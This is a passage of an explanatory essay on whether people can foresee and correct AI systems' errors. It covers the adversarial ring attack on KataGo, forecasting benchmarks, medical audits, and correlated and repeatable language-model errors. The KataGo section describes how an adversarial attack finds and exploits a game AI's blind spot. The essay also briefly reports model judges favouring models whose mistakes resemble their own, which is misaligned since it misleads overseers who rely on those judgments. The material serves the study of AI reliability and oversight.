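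People had found some other errors by reasoning. A ladder is a long chase across the board, often the first tactic that beginners learn, and Go programs often misjudge whether the fleeing stones will escape. KataGo's developer had already added separate code for ladders to deal with this. Michael Dennis, one of the paper's authors, also constructed a position by hand in which Black can always win by connecting neighboring groups whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. That position is unlikely to arise in a real game, but the ring attack works in game after game.

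Being able to correct a mistake is different from being able to foresee it. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do substantially better on purpose. Their definition has an all-knowing observer choose when the person takes over. KataGo fails this test badly, because amateurs can save the ring almost every time if they are told when to take over. To foresee the error, they would also have to know when KataGo was about to make it.

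Publishing the attack let people learn about KataGo's flaw with rings of stones. The program had been efficient about rings relative to people who had never heard of the flaw, but not relative to those who had. Publication also exposed errors in share prices, but traders corrected those errors by exploiting them. KataGo doesn't change when someone beats it, only when someone trains it again.

### What a program could learn from its own losses

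The version of KataGo in each of these matches was frozen. A program that studied its losses would soon stop losing to the same attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding it. But what the program learns doesn't generalize to new attacks. The earlier theorem that a machine needs only a limited number of repairs assumes that the mix of cases stays the same, and each new attacker changes that mix.

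A program also has to lose games because of a flaw before it can learn to correct that flaw. KataGo had always learned from games against itself, but both sides had the same blind spot, so neither exploited it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this kind of training caused the flaw. Developers could instead train attackers against the program, as in the nine-round arms race, but there the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defenses. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

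Constant learning would also make a program harder to search for flaws, because an attacker's frozen copy of it would go out of date. When Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker against a newer KataGo, its win rate against the old version fell from 97% to 56%. But the ring attack still worked after years of further training and a change of network design, so new versions aren't safe just because they are different.

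A beginner can learn to avoid the attack from a sentence or two of advice. KataGo can't read the advice, and training on thousands of examples taught it to handle only some variations of the attack. Arbital's argument depends on the AI being able to follow any reasoning people use to predict its errors, which KataGo can't do. Its losses are strong evidence that superhuman skill isn't enough for efficiency, but weaker evidence about an AI that can understand a description of its mistakes. Language models can read such descriptions, but they have weaknesses too.

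## Tests of whether people and markets can improve on AI forecasts

Language models now compete with the best human forecasters on questions like whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. Most comparisons rank forecasters by accuracy, but a ranking usually can't show whether the AI's errors are foreseeable, since even a much less accurate person may have information that would improve the AI's forecasts. The direct test is to blend the AI's forecasts with a person's, using a weight chosen from past questions, and see whether the blend is more accurate than the AI alone on new ones.

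If an AI's forecasts are less accurate on average than a public market price, that alone shows the AI isn't efficient relative to people who see the price, because they could do better by using the price instead. But an AI that is more accurate than the price may still be inefficient, since people might be able to use the price to correct some of its errors.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

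Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from theirs. Half the questions on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, come from platforms where people bet on or forecast future events. A program generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

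The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. The benchmark results so far don't establish whether these systems and the superforecasters differ in accuracy.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems answered later questions. The institute compares them by adjusting for each question's difficulty, and acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December.

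Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with two-year-old forecasts by people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their predictions. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which do better than individuals. Good Judgment also complains that many of the questions, such as whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike those its clients ask.

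Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute's own caveats support the company's point about the old forecasts. The objection matters more for comparing people's forecasts with those of machines than for testing whether an AI is efficient. If adding the views of people working alone improved an AI's forecasts, the AI would be inefficient whether or not those people were at their best.

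The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a newer comparison called FutureEval. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions given to AI bots, without letting the bots see their forecasts. The organizers used the other questions to choose the ten best bots, then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast. Choosing the bots on separate questions kept lucky guesses from inflating their score in the final comparison.

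Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals in each tournament. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
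| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in Metaculus's open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, on 20 August. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

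Two teams can get the same score with different forecasts. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though Metaculus warns that there were few questions of each type. Combining forecasts helps most when forecasters of similar ability make different mistakes, so people and bots that nearly tie could still improve each other's forecasts a lot.

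Metaculus tested teams of bots. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams that added between one and nine weaker bots scored around −2. The difference may be partly chance, but it would also be expected if weaker bots could correct some of the best bot's errors. Adding many more bots made the forecasts worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer tournament.

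Combining weak forecasters' answers with carefully chosen weights can improve accuracy. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models questions from a prediction market without letting them search the web. A simple formula, with weights learned from older questions, combined their answers into forecasts more accurate than those of any single model. Douven tested the formula on 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, so no model could have learned the answers.

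### What the market price adds

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, using a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents search the news and forecast each question independently. Another agent looks for disagreements among the forecasts and searches for facts that might resolve the disagreements. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median forecast. The difference was not statistically significant.

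Alur and colleagues then blended the system's forecasts with prediction-market prices, using weights that added up to one. They scored each forecast with weights fitted to the others.

| Questions | AI alone | Price alone | Blend | Weight on the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.14 |
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.67 |

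In the heavily traded markets, the blend of the AI's forecast and the market price was more accurate than either alone. Its Brier score was 0.020 lower than the AI's, the same improvement as correcting a predictable error of about 14 percentage points in every forecast. The AI was clearly not efficient relative to an observer who knew the price. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, with five forecast dates each, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

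On the ForecastBench questions, combining the AI's forecasts with the market price made them slightly worse. The AI had already seen the price, which improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075 (lower is better). It seems to have used most of the information in the price, as Arbital's argument would predict for a correction that the AI can read. But with only 76 questions, the best weight on the price could plausibly be anywhere between 0 and 0.58.

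The system's performance also depends heavily on recent information. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues tested it on live markets, 64 of which closed within days. With web search, it scored 0.100 on those 64, close to the market's 0.111. Without search, it scored 0.361, worse than if it had answered 50% every time. Anyone who had read the news could have predicted many of those errors.

Most AI forecasters don't use the price nearly as well. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) reanalyzed 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. With that many entries, a few would appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests and found that none did significantly better.

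ForecastBench shows entrants a price from ten days before their forecasts are due and scores them against the more accurate price on the due date. Dominus describes the entrants as losing to the price they had been shown, which would have been slightly easier to beat. On the public leaderboard, which has fewer entries, 75% still scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

ForecastBench's own test models typically forecast better when given the market price, but they would have done better still by simply repeating it. The models answer the same questions with and without the price, and are scored on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points. The typical model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have earned 70.9.

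Two entries came close to clearly beating the market. Cassi's system had a Brier score 0.022 lower than the market's, and the superforecasters' median was 0.017 lower. Tested on their own, both results are statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that testing them separately is fair because other people had already singled them out in the public argument. Even if Cassi's lead is real, its forecasts would have to be blended with the market price to test whether the price could still improve them.

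### Whether AI can correct the market

Researchers more often ask the reverse question, whether an AI has information that the market lacks, because the answer is worth money. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a group that builds forecasting systems, used 25 rounds of ForecastBench data. For each model, the researchers fitted one formula that predicted outcomes from the price alone and another that also used the model's forecast.

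The researchers measured the improvement by the average gain in the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A gain of 0.09 means the formula gives about 9% more probability to the actual outcome on average. Adding a language model's forecast produced a gain of about 0.001, after the researchers corrected for the small improvement in fit that comes from adding any variable. The gain didn't grow as newer models came out between 2024 and 2026. Adding a superforecaster's forecast produced a gain of about 0.09, though this figure comes from only one round.

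So the market is close to efficient relative to most language models, but perhaps not relative to superforecasters. The AIA Forecaster, which does much more research than the models in the Vaticinus study, may be an exception among AI systems, since it lowered the score of heavily traded markets from 0.111 to 0.106. The Vaticinus study also found a larger gain, 0.004, for systems that outside teams had built to do research and use tools, but almost all of it came from a single round.

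*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) also tested whether AI systems could improve on a market. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok searched the web and forecast all 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the bookmakers' odds, although the best model's score was within 0.002 of theirs. The models could also place imaginary bets. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini lost money betting against the bookmakers' favorite. Grok made money on such bets but placed only five.

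The four models chose the same most likely result in 92% of the matches, and their probabilities followed the odds closely. An AI that mostly repeats the market can't do much to correct it. Good Judgment raises the same worry about ForecastBench, where one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. The Vaticinus study cites Jeddi and colleagues (2026), who found that better models agree more closely with the human consensus and therefore add less when combined with it.

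The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions with the market's. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and its written explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently done better. Before the September 2025 rate cut, for example, they gave it a 100% chance, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. Good Judgment chose this example, which covers only one decision.

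### Errors with a known direction

AI forecasters tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, a bias that an observer can correct without knowing anything about the question. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 60% when the true chance is 85%. Even when an outcome was certain, the models often answered 95% on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. Alur and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from training in which people rate the models' answers.

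Telling the models to be bolder didn't help much, but adjusting the forecasts with a formula did. The formula multiplies the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by √3 and converts the result back into a probability. This raises a forecast of 70% to 81%, lowers one of 30% to 19%, and leaves 50% unchanged. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, it improved the Brier score of the ten agents' average forecast from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

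The multiplier came from an earlier theoretical paper, so Alur and colleagues hadn't fitted it to these questions. Someone who knew about the bias could therefore have improved the forecasts in advance. The finished AIA Forecaster applies the formula automatically, which removes much of the bias but probably not all of it, since a multiplier of 2.27 would have worked slightly better.

The superforecasters' median forecast was also too close to 50%, and a multiplier of 1.72 improved it most. Even with that correction, it scored slightly worse than the AIA Forecaster. A median can be too cautious even if everyone in the group is calibrated, because each person may have different evidence pointing the same way.

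All four models were also underconfident about the World Cup, where the results they rated most likely happened more often than they predicted. But Ding and colleagues found that favorites did unusually well, with teams given about a 62% chance by the odds winning 78% of the time. Data from one tournament can't show whether the models are consistently underconfident or favorites just happened to win more often than usual.

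AI systems are weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of a stock-market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. This poor accuracy suggests that people may be able to improve on AI forecasts of a policy's effects, though it doesn't by itself show which way to correct them.

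Forecasts of AI progress seem to err in a known direction. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize) by the end of the year, and AI went on to solve one.

A single surprise proves little, and so does a list of surprises compiled after the fact. The stronger evidence is that the errors keep going in the same direction year after year. If they do, an observer who knew the record could have improved each new forecast by raising it. Some experts Alexander mentions disagree that there is a problem.

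If people and AI systems both underestimate AI progress, comparing their forecasts won't reveal the error and averaging them won't remove it. To detect the error, an observer would need the record of past errors, which AI systems can also read. If an AI had that record and kept making the mistake, this would count against Arbital's argument, unless the AI had good reason to expect the pattern to end soon.

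### How much of the future anyone could predict

An AI forecaster could be hard to correct because it is extremely capable, or because the questions are too unpredictable for anyone to do much better. No observer can remove the part of its error that comes from irreducible uncertainty.

Suppose an AI has a Brier score of 0.12 on a set of questions, and the best possible forecaster with the same information would score 0.11. No observer with that information can lower the AI's score by more than 0.01, so its foreseeable errors can be no larger than about 10 percentage points on a typical question (0.1² = 0.01). The AI would be nearly efficient even if it were no better than a good human forecaster.

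Small foreseeable errors are also hard to detect. Suppose an AI answers 50% on every question, and an observer can tell whether the right probability is 45% or 55%. Correcting the forecasts lowers the Brier score by only 0.0025 on average, but it changes the score on any single question by about 0.05 in either direction. The observer would need about 1,600 independent questions for the expected gain to equal two standard errors. The spring 2026 comparison between professionals and bots had 99 questions.

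Daniel Reeves thinks that the best human forecasters may be near the limit of what can be predicted. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2010 study Reeves co-wrote, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on films' box-office earnings. If so many people with money at stake improved so little on simple models, what they still missed may be mostly unpredictable.

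Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies that sports are a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games unpredictable. In the football data, markets improved on a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score, compared with 0.13 for Metaculus's professional forecasters, who mostly answer geopolitical questions. Reeves and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by looking separately at games between strong and weak teams, and found that the markets still had only a small advantage.

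Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people instead of leveling off near them, but he expects only limited gains in forecasting. He roughly estimates that if a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. He gets the lower figure by assuming that AI will improve on the best people by as much as the markets in Reeves's study improved on simple models, and the higher one by assuming a lead like that of chess engines over human champions.

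The limit probably differs a lot between subjects. Alexander suggests that a sufficiently intelligent forecaster might know almost for certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, because the answer depends on facts about technology and economics that someone could in principle work out. On such questions, an AI that only matches today's superforecasters could be making large errors. People still might not be able to foresee those errors, even if a much better forecaster could.

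### What emergency doctors know that a score doesn't

In medicine, researchers have tested directly whether experts have information that an algorithm lacks. Rohan Alur, who later helped build the AIA Forecaster, worked on one such test with a different group. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes the test, which covered patients who came to an emergency department with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard screening score, calculated from a few measurements such as blood pressure, also estimates which patients need hospital care.

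Alur and colleagues paired patients whose inputs to the score were the same or nearly the same. They then swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs and repeated this many times. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond those inputs, their real decisions should match the outcomes no better than the swapped ones.

For example, suppose that in 100 pairs the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and that exactly one patient in each pair turned out to need hospital care. Doctors with no information beyond the score would admit the right patient in about 50 pairs, give or take five. If they admitted the right one in 65, they almost certainly had information that the score didn't reflect.

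The real doctors passed the test. Their decisions appeared to contain information missing from the score, although the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. The doctors may have noticed how a patient looked or learned something from talking with the patient. The test doesn't identify what they knew, and it assumes that admitting a patient doesn't itself change the recorded outcome.

The score was therefore inefficient relative to the doctors, but it is a simple tool. An AI that could read the whole medical record might already have some of the information behind the doctors' decisions. The same test would work on such an AI if there were enough patients whom it couldn't tell apart.

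In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah used an idea related to multicalibration to work out when a hospital should listen to its doctors. They sorted patients into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen kind could tell who was more likely to have the condition, then checked whether doctors could. The doctors' judgment should improve the prediction in groups where they could, and the algorithm could safely leave it out elsewhere.

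On a task of classifying chest X-rays, algorithms often did better than radiologists overall. But the radiologists' judgment improved the algorithms' predictions for a subset of nearly 30% of patients, who could be identified in advance. An algorithm can therefore be more accurate on average and still make foreseeable errors in a large, identifiable minority of cases.

### Why people often make AI's answers worse

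People who work with an AI often do worse than the AI would alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

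The people may still have known something useful. In most of these experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and decided what to do with it, and nobody calculated how much weight each judgment deserved. Someone with useful knowledge could still overrule the AI far too often.

Whether a person's estimate improves on the machine's depends on the weight it gets. In the earlier example of estimating hydrogen in stars, the person's errors were three times as large as the machine's and unrelated to them, and giving the person a weight of 0.1 helped a little. With equal weights, the average squared error becomes 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5 times as large as the machine's alone. Any weight above 0.2 makes the combined estimate worse than the machine's alone, so a person who treats the machine as an equal partner will make the estimate worse, even though their information would have improved it at a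 lower weight.

Experiments on whether people can foresee an AI's errors need to separate what people know from how well they use it. Combining human and AI forecasts with fitted weights tests what people know. An experiment in which people make the final decision tests both at once. If they do poorly, they may have had useful knowledge and used it badly, so the result is weak evidence that the AI is efficient.

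People can also give an AI too little weight when they have no useful knowledge of their own. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a randomized trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 could have scored much higher by copying its answers, just as many models on ForecastBench would have done better by copying the market price.

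## How the errors of language models change as the models improve

Tests on doctors and forecasters show whether people can correct a particular system at one point in time, whereas Arbital claims that errors become harder to foresee as systems become more capable. Language models have clearly become more accurate, but rarer or smaller errors can be just as foreseeable if they are still in the same direction.

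### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. This lets researchers split a model's error on a question into bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the truth. Variance is the average squared distance between its answers and that average. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias.

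Suppose a star contains 100 units of hydrogen, and two versions of a model each give one of two answers with equal probability.

| Version | Possible answers | Average answer | Bias squared | Variance | Average squared error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 108 or 112 | 110 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| New | 98 or 104 | 101 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The new version is much more accurate, although its answers scatter more. If the old version is also about 10 units too high on other stars, someone who has checked a few can subtract 10 from the rest. Correcting the new version's average excess of 1 would help very little.

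However, an error that repeats isn't always predictable. The machine described earlier, which answered 100 for stars of 60 and 140 units, had no variance, but nobody could predict its errors without some way of telling the stars apart.

Errors from scatter are partly predictable. If the new version answers 104, an observer who asks it many more times will find that its answers average 101 and will rightly expect 104 to be too high. Averaging two independent answers halves the variance. A model whose answers scatter widely is therefore not efficient relative to people who can ask it the same question several times.

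### The measurements in *The Hot Mess of AI*

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two parts of error in Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They generally asked each question at least 30 times. The questions included multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and a set that tests for dangerous tendencies. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 if a model always makes the same error and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

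The result most relevant to efficiency comes from Hägele and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance, or inconsistency, stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Increasing model size therefore removed mostly inconsistent errors on easy questions, while on the hardest it reduced repeated errors at least as fast as inconsistent ones.

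The second pattern was clearer in a toy problem, where they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, as if they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

Models' answers also varied more when they reasoned for longer. Since models reason longer about harder questions, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but less consistent. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can, whichever model is reasoning, so the pattern might come from the questions and not the models. Hägele and colleagues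 also found that giving models a larger budget for reasoning slightly reduced the share of error from variance in every model except Sonnet 4, which adds to the doubt that the pattern comes from the models.

Critics also objected to the paper's vocabulary. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM complains that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is far from the ordinary one and that the paper switches between the two. A model whose answers vary may still have a consistent goal. But the technical measurement is the useful one for judging whether errors are foreseeable.

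Variance is also much easier to remove than bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. Averaging ten answers cut the variance to about a tenth and left the bias unchanged. An observer who averages enough answers is left with the error that repeats across them, and can reduce it only by knowing something about its pattern.

Averaging works less well within a single long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes how an invented fact that appears by chance can become a lasting error, because the model continues from what it has already written. In tests on a Qwen3 model, with a larger one as the reference, the model's uncertainty about its next words halved almost immediately after its first unsupported claim, but its departure from the reference lasted much longer. Perhaps nobody can foresee which false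 claim will appear, but a reader who has spotted it can more easily guess the direction of later errors.

### Changes of mind that an observer can predict

A model that reasons before answering can change the probability it assigns to a claim. If an observer can tell that further reasoning will raise that probability from 60% to 70% on average, the model should already assign 70%. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The test is named after the martingale, a mathematical sequence whose next value is, on average, equal to its current one.

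He and colleagues had GPT-4o read a model's reasoning and rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text supported a claim at each stage. They then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will move 5 percentage points further upward, on average, than one that starts at 30%.

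Six models were tested on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views, and on whether a conference should accept a research paper. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, meaning that the models tended to move further toward the side they already favored. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. The overall average was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none.

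A predictable change of mind shows that something is wrong, but not which belief is at fault. Let b be the starting belief, b′ the later one and Y the outcome. If both beliefs are efficient relative to an observer who sees them, then E[Y | b] = b and E[Y | b, b′] = b′, and averaging the second equation over b′ gives

E[b′ | b] = b.

If the observer can predict the change, at least one of the two beliefs is inefficient. It could be the starting belief. For example, AI forecasters tend to stay too close to 50%, so moving their forecasts further from 50% might improve them.

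The accuracy data suggest that the error is often in the later beliefs. On forecasting questions, combinations of model and instructions with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, even after He and colleagues controlled for differences such as the choice of model. They didn't establish the same link for the conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

Random mistakes in the ratings are unlikely to have produced the positive scores. If GPT-4o rates a starting belief too high, the next change will look like a fall, which lowers the score. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents in biochemistry and uses their earlier beliefs to correct for this noise. He and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they didn't systematically study models trained by trial and error to reason at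 length, as leading models now are.

### Different models make the same mistakes

If models from different companies make the same mistakes, comparing their answers won't expose those mistakes, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. However, a person who has studied one model's failures can then predict some of another's.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance. For example, if two models each answered 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. If they actually agreed on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity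 would be 0.5. The two models would then share more than half of their errors.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer.

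Later studies found the overlap in many settings:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 people on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.
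- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three older models' forecasting errors, though any two forecasters will err together when an event surprises them both.

Kohli used a standard formula to express the overlap as a number of independent votes. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. This makes it less likely that several AI systems betting against one another would remove each other's errors.

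Choosing models from different companies reduces their shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. If one model accepts 10% of false statements and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them if their errors are unrelated, and 5% if their errors overlap completely. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted the same false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that rate rose slightly.

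How much the models' errors overlap also depends on the format of the question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found some open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science that none of them answered correctly. When the science questions were multiple choice, almost every one was answered correctly by at least one model.

Some of these errors consistently lean in one direction. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model estimated that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, though the Llama model was more accurate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that six leading models, when looking for errors in records of AI agents' work, each leaned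 toward either raising too many false alarms or missing too many failures. An outsider who knew which way a judge leaned could adjust for it without being any better at finding the errors.

### Easy questions and famous theorems

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer checked every step. The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported how leading models did on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, failed on 6.6% of its attempts.

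A correctly checked proof has no errors for mathematicians to predict or correct, partly because the checker rejects failed attempts before anyone relies on them. Models have no such checker when they count mugs or judge which unproved conjectures are true. The proof is therefore stronger evidence that a model with a checker can be epistemically efficient than that the model's mathematical judgment is efficient without one.

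About 73% of the wrong answers on the exam came from visual errors, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning did little to fix them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, the share of image question groups that it answered correctly every time rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, while the share for mathematical and rule-following groups rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. A model that misreads a picture may have only that misreading to reason from. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests harder visual tasks, such as counting connected regions. The best of six models solved 10.6% of them in July, while three people averaged 96.1%.

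Kelly and colleagues asked each model each question six times, so their scores also show how repeatable the errors are. The scores include the chance that a model fails one attempt at a question and the chance that it fails all of four attempts. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a model will fail three more attempts at a question it has already failed once.

| Model | Fails one attempt | Fails four attempts | After one failure, fails three more |
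|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.3% | 10.1% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 2.0% | 63% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |

The better models made fewer errors, but those errors didn't become random. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most accurate of all 18 models on a single attempt, and its few failures were the most repeatable, though they came from only about a dozen questions. This fits what Hägele and colleagues found for easy questions.

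Someone who has seen GPT-6.2 Astra fail one of these questions can confidently predict that it will fail the same question again, but predicting the first failure is harder. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in groups of four that differ only in details, and found that failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in its group. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but made few errors on the other three. The errors repeat across attempts, and even across different companies' models, but they do not follow a rule that a person could easily state.

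About 8% of the wrong answers do follow such a rule. In these, the model either solved the familiar version of a puzzle after someone had changed a detail, or accepted a false premise. A person who changes the key condition of a famous riddle can therefore guess which wrong answer a model is likely to give.

Even on this exam, the best models were more accurate than the typical person. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. People working without tools got 90.8% right on the original question from each group, and Kelly and colleagues had already removed questions that more than one person in four got wrong. But people did best on images and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the models did the reverse. A person whose errors differ this much from a model's can help correct the model despite being less accurate.

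The exam exaggerates how common such errors are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. But most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the failures of older models helped to predict some failures of newer ones.

### Why training can leave a direction in the errors

Arbital's argument assumes that a capable machine tries to be accurate, but developers train language models to score well, which is slightly different. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common scoring methods teach models to state falsehoods confidently.

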